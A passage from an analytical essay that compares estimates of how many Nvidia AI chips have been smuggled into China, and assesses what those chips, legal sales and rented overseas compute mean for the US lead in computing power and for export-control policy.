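Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 by projecting the CNAS figure forward, so this isn't independent evidence either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites the wide range of such estimates as a reason for the US government to monitor cloud providers more closely. Burga makes a similar complaint.

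### Gigawatts and customs records

SemiAnalysis gives a larger figure that does not rely on the CNAS model. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, excluding chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. The figure comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, which tracks where AI chips are made and where they go. Nanos and colleagues describe the underlying pattern, in which the supply chain ships many more GPUs than data centers outside China report installing.

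This kind of estimate can include smuggling that no reporter or prosecutor has noticed. It can also include chips that weren't smuggled, such as those in a warehouse or in a data center that SemiAnalysis has missed. Patel and colleagues give no error range and don't say which years the 1.5 gigawatts covers.

It is also hard to convert gigawatts into a number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* apparently assumes one kilowatt per chip. But a server with eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H200s. If SemiAnalysis counts only the power of the chips themselves, about 700 watts each, the number rises to 2.1 million. If the chips were all B300s, which draw about 1,400 watts, there would be only 1.1 million, but they would equal about 4 million H100s. So 1.5 gigawatts could mean anything from 1.2 million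 to 4 million H100-equivalents, or somewhat less if the figure includes power for cooling.

Customs records provide a rough check on these totals. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone, slightly more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

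Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in public statistics for 2026. The 276,000 B300-equivalents in the Blackwell report's projection would cost about $15 billion at the report's B300 price, so the two figures are at least of the same order of magnitude. The $11 billion may include ordinary servers, and perhaps some of the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates entered China under license. It would exclude any servers that smugglers declared as something else.

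| Author | Period | Estimate | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Chips | Simulation of small vendors and front companies |
| Institute for Progress | 2026, projected | 276,000 (about 1.05 million H100-equivalents) | B300-equivalents | CNAS median as a constant share of production |
| Zakaria of ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | H100-equivalents | CNAS estimate projected forward |
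| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | H100-equivalents | Alleged diversion cases combined with resale market |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025 | About $3 billion, through Malaysia only | Dollars | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records |
| Patel and colleagues | Not stated; published November 2026 | More than 1.5 | Gigawatts | Tracking of chip production and destinations |
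| Nanos and colleagues | 2026 | At least $11 billion | Dollars | Customs records and average server prices |

The figures in the table are more compatible than they look. Adding the Blackwell report's projection for 2026 to Epoch AI's median through 2025 gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is within the range that 1.5 gigawatts could represent. This is weak confirmation, because many other totals would also fall within that range. A much rougher estimate is enough to support Burga's description of the smuggling as "extensive". Even 180,000 H100-equivalents would be worth about $4.5 billion at the H100 price in his proposal, more than a hundred times what the LPP exception would have let one firm import in a year.

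## What smuggled chips add to Chinese computing power

China makes so few advanced AI chips that even a small share of US-designed chips would add a lot to its supply. In the Blackwell report, Burga and his co-authors at the Institute for Progress expect Chinese companies to make 167,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. Smuggling 4% of US-designed chips would bring in another 276,000, more than all Chinese chipmakers together would add.

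Burga and his co-authors measure the US lead by dividing the compute that US companies obtain from 2026 production by the compute that Chinese companies obtain. They expect US designers to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents. US companies get 75% of the chips that don't go to China, and companies in partner countries get the rest. With no exports or smuggling to China, US companies obtain about 5.17 million, 31 times China's 167,000.

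If China smuggles 4%, its total rises to 443,000 and the US lead falls from 31 times to 11.7 times. This assumes that chipmakers can expand supply, so other buyers lose nothing. If they can't, US companies get 75% of the remaining 6.61 million, or about 4.96 million, and the lead is 11.2 times. The two results are close because smuggling takes so few chips away from US companies. Nearly all of the fall in the lead comes from China's low starting point.

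The table applies the same arithmetic to other cases. The 0.3% and 8.6% shares correspond to 10,000 and 300,000 smuggled H100s in 2024.

| Case for 2026 | US chips reaching China (B300-equivalents) | China's new compute (B300-equivalents) | US lead if supply can expand | US lead if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0 | 167,000 | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, 0.3% smuggled | 20,000 | 187,000 | 28 | 28 |
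| No exports, 4% smuggled | 276,000 | 443,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| No exports, 8.6% smuggled | 590,000 | 757,000 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Conservative B30A sales | 1.13 million | 1.3 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline B30A sales | 1.95 million | 2.1 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The size of the US lead is therefore almost as uncertain as the number of smuggled chips. At the low end, smuggling hardly changes the lead, and at the high end it removes more than three-quarters of it. Correcting the 4% for the weaker A100s among the smuggled chips lowers the 2026 projection to about 200,000 B300-equivalents and gives a lead of about 14.

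The forecast of Chinese production is also uncertain. It averages a SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei's output would fall to 62,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 and a Bloomberg forecast that it would rise to 160,000, then adds 50% for other Chinese designers. Smuggling makes more difference to the lead if China produces fewer chips itself. With only the SemiAnalysis forecast, the lead would be 56x without smuggling and 14x with it. With only Bloomberg's, it would be 22x without smuggling and 10x with it.

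### Legal sales

Legal sales could have a much larger effect than smuggling. In the conservative B30A scenario, China buys 26% of the chips Nvidia was planning to produce, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. That is four times the assumed quantity of smuggled chips. In the most aggressive scenario, where other US chip companies also sell to China, China obtains 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States.

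IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeats the analysis for the H200. A training cluster of H200s delivers about 70% as much performance per dollar as one of B300s, so IFP assumes that the same Chinese spending buys less compute.

The estimated US lead depends on how US companies use their Blackwells. Chips calculate faster but less accurately with shorter numbers. Blackwells can use 4-bit numbers, which makes a B300 three times as fast as it is at 8 bits, while H200s and Huawei's chips can't go below 8 bits. With unlimited H200 sales, IFP puts the US lead between 1.3 and 4.0 if US companies stay at 8 bits, and between 2.1 and 6.7 if they take full advantage of 4-bit calculation. (One sentence in the report attaches the first range to 4-bit use, but the figures only make sense the other way round.) The summary gives the overall range as 1.2 to 6.7, a negligible difference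 at the low end.

IFP assumes that China would smuggle some Blackwells even if it could buy H200s freely. China wouldn't need to smuggle in the B30A scenarios, because B30As offer roughly the same performance per dollar as B300s. H200s don't match that, and smuggled Blackwells would be China's only source of fast 4-bit calculation. This makes smuggling more important than the 31-to-11.7 comparison suggests. Without exports or smuggling, IFP puts the US lead at 21x if everyone uses 8 bits and 49x if US companies use 4-bit calculation. By the same method, 276,000 smuggled B300s would reduce those leads to about 10x and 11.5x, removing most of the advantage that US companies would gain from 4-bit calculation.

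Actual H200 sales have been tiny by comparison. ChinaTalk left the orders out of its supply-side count of Chinese compute because they were unconfirmed and in "regulatory limbo". Grunewald later estimated that 40,000 H200s had been imported under license. That is about 10,500 B300-equivalents, less than a twentieth of the smuggled quantity that Burga and his co-authors project for 2026. The year has therefore looked more like their leaky-ban scenario than any of their scenarios with legal sales. IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in significant volumes if Washington allowed it.

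### Smuggled chips in China's total

The ratios above cover one year's production. The American lead in installed compute is smaller. In October 2025, the Institute for Progress put it at about five to one in AI supercomputing capacity. China bought many American chips before Washington restricted each model, including about 1.5 million H20s. But production is growing so fast that one year can change the installed total considerably. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that leading designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. The 6.89 million B300-equivalents forecast for 2026 would add roughly 17 million H100-equivalents on the 8-bit measure that Epoch AI uses.

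Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. It estimates that legal imports and domestic production together supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, around four times the nearly 300,000 in the known smuggling allegations. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would make up about 35% of China's total, including smuggled chips. The low end of its range, 290,000, would make up 19%, and the high end, 1.6 million, would make up 57%. The median is about as much compute as the American AI developer xAI had at the time.

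The CNAS median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone looks large beside China's main legal supply of American chips. All the H20s China bought before the April 2025 ban came to about 224,000 H100-equivalents. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), smuggling on this scale significantly undermines US attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. That conclusion is much stronger at the median than at the bottom of the CNAS range, where 10,000 chips would be a minor supplement.

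ChinaTalk arrives at a lower share because it uses a lower smuggling estimate and also counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
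| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |

China's total computing power, including rented chips, is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Without the rented chips, smuggled chips make up a quarter of the compute inside China. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's 660,000 raises that share to a third, so the two groups largely agree about the rest of China's supply.

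A separate ChinaTalk estimate starts from demand, adding up the compute that Chinese companies would need to train models and serve customers. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts the results of the two methods at 2.5 to 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the demand estimate relies on some large guesses. The largest part of its estimate for running models is business use, which ChinaTalk sets at about 40% of the US level, although neither Chinese nor Western companies disclose much about it.

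H100-equivalents don't account for memory, which is the H20's strength. Smuggled H100s and Blackwells therefore probably make up a larger share of China's capacity to train models than of its capacity to run them. But Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how many of them work well in large clusters.

### Renting chips abroad

Remote access is the source most likely to matter more than smuggling. ChinaTalk's median estimate for remote access is more than twice its own median for smuggled chips, and about one and a half times Epoch AI's. Remote access also has plenty of room to grow. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent commercially.

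ChinaTalk's figure is even less certain than the smuggling estimates. ChinaTalk starts with known clusters that Chinese companies use abroad, most importantly one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and then applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

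ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is a weak reason, since the chips in a training cluster need fast connections to one another, not to the developer's office. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* mentions reports of people carrying suitcases full of storage drives abroad and training models on rented servers there.

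The same article cites a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips while BIS was not enforcing its license requirement. ChinaTalk would count such chips as remote access if people in China use them, and Epoch AI leaves them out because they never entered China. But many of these sales were also smuggling under BIS's reading of the rules. So some of the compute that makes smuggling seem less important may come from breaches of those rules.

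In late August 2026, AsiaAI.FYI's *U.S. Cloud Export Controls* reported that the Commerce Department was planning rules on remote access for the autumn. A rule followed in November. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute (about 760 H100s or 200 B300s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. A data center that later starts serving such customers also needs a license, and one already serving them above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

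Like the old LPP exception, the threshold gives customers a reason to split their orders. A Chinese company could rent a few hundred chips at each of many sites. But a new data center costs far more than a new shell company, and BIS counts sites together if they are networked to work as one. At 760 H100s per site, ChinaTalk's figure of a million H100-equivalents would require more than 1,300 separate data centers.

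An exemption for recommendation systems may be easier to exploit. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the exemption covers systems that online shops and social media companies use. ByteDance, which built TikTok around such a system, is also a major AI developer, and the same chips can often be used for both recommendations and AI development.

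The rule also depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers. Location verification can show that a chip is still in Johor, but not who is renting it. ChinaTalk proposes requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, which would address this gap more directly than anything in Burga's proposal for chips.

Even if Chinese companies now get more compute from renting than from smuggling, smuggled chips give them more secure access. Washington can cut off a rented cluster by changing the rules and pressing the company that runs it, but it can't do that to a smuggled server in Shanghai. If the November rule works, companies that lose access to rented chips will have a stronger reason to buy smuggled ones, so a fall in renting may increase smuggling.

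### Whether the controls still work

Burga's work supports the view that the controls have achieved a good deal despite smuggling. In the rebuilding.tech proposal he calls them easily circumvented, but in the Blackwell report he and his co-authors write that the controls "have succeeded" in preserving a large US lead, and that Chinese tech firms repeatedly name the shortage of chips as their main bottleneck. These claims are compatible, because any one shipment may be easy to smuggle while China as a whole still can't get nearly enough chips.

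In the scenarios, a ban with 4% smuggling limits China's new compute in 2026 to 443,000 B300-equivalents, roughly 850,000 fewer than the 1.3 million or so it would get with conservative B30A sales. Stopping the smuggling would remove at most another 276,000. On these assumptions, having the ban matters about three times as much as enforcing it perfectly. Better enforcement could still cut what China gets under the ban by more than 60%, a large gain from measures that take no legal sales away from American companies.

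That 60% is probably an upper limit, because some buyers who couldn't get smuggled chips would rent computing power abroad instead. They couldn't easily switch to Chinese chips, since Huawei's production is expected by IFP to fall well short of demand, and any chips they bought from Huawei would mostly be taken from other buyers.

### Efficiency and Chinese chips

Chatham House points to better algorithms, which would make up for China's chip shortage if Chinese developers were far ahead in efficiency. But the Institute for Progress credits DeepSeek only with matching its US competitors, and if both sides get similar results from each chip, the side with more chips keeps its advantage. That side can also find new efficiencies faster, since frontier developers probably use most of their development compute on internal research rather than training the models they release.

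On a podcast that ChinaTalk quotes, Jensen Huang pointed out that AI work can run on many chips in parallel and asked why China couldn't use four or ten times as many weaker ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Some critics of the export controls add that Washington has sped this up by giving Huawei a captive market. Asia Society's *America’s Technology Siege Is Working* argues that this overstates how good Chinese chips are and how fast they are replacing American ones.

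Using ten times as many chips requires the capacity to make them. Burga and his co-authors estimate that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processors in 2025, after adjusting for quality. After also allowing for the larger share of defective chips in Chinese production, they put the effective gap at about 170 to 180 times. Memory may be the tighter limit. They expect China to make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or 55,000 B300-equivalents. That would cover only a third of the Chinese chip production they assume, so the rest would need stockpiled or illicitly imported memory.

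Huawei plans to improve its chips and connect more of them into single systems, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. David Feith, in Hudson Institute's *AI American Dream*, says Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's best chip could widen to 17 times by 2027. Huawei's latest chip as of mid-2026, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

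Some of China's "domestic" compute also depends on evading export controls. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts are known to have taken apart contained processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Through 2024, Huawei reportedly had TSMC make 2.9 million Ascend processors illicitly. Huawei could in principle have built all the Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count from that stock, since they would need about 1.9 million processors, with two in each 910C. Estimates of smuggled chips exclude these processors, although their computing power, equivalent to 290,000 B300s, is slightly more than that of all the chips Burga and his co-authors expect China to smuggle in 2026.
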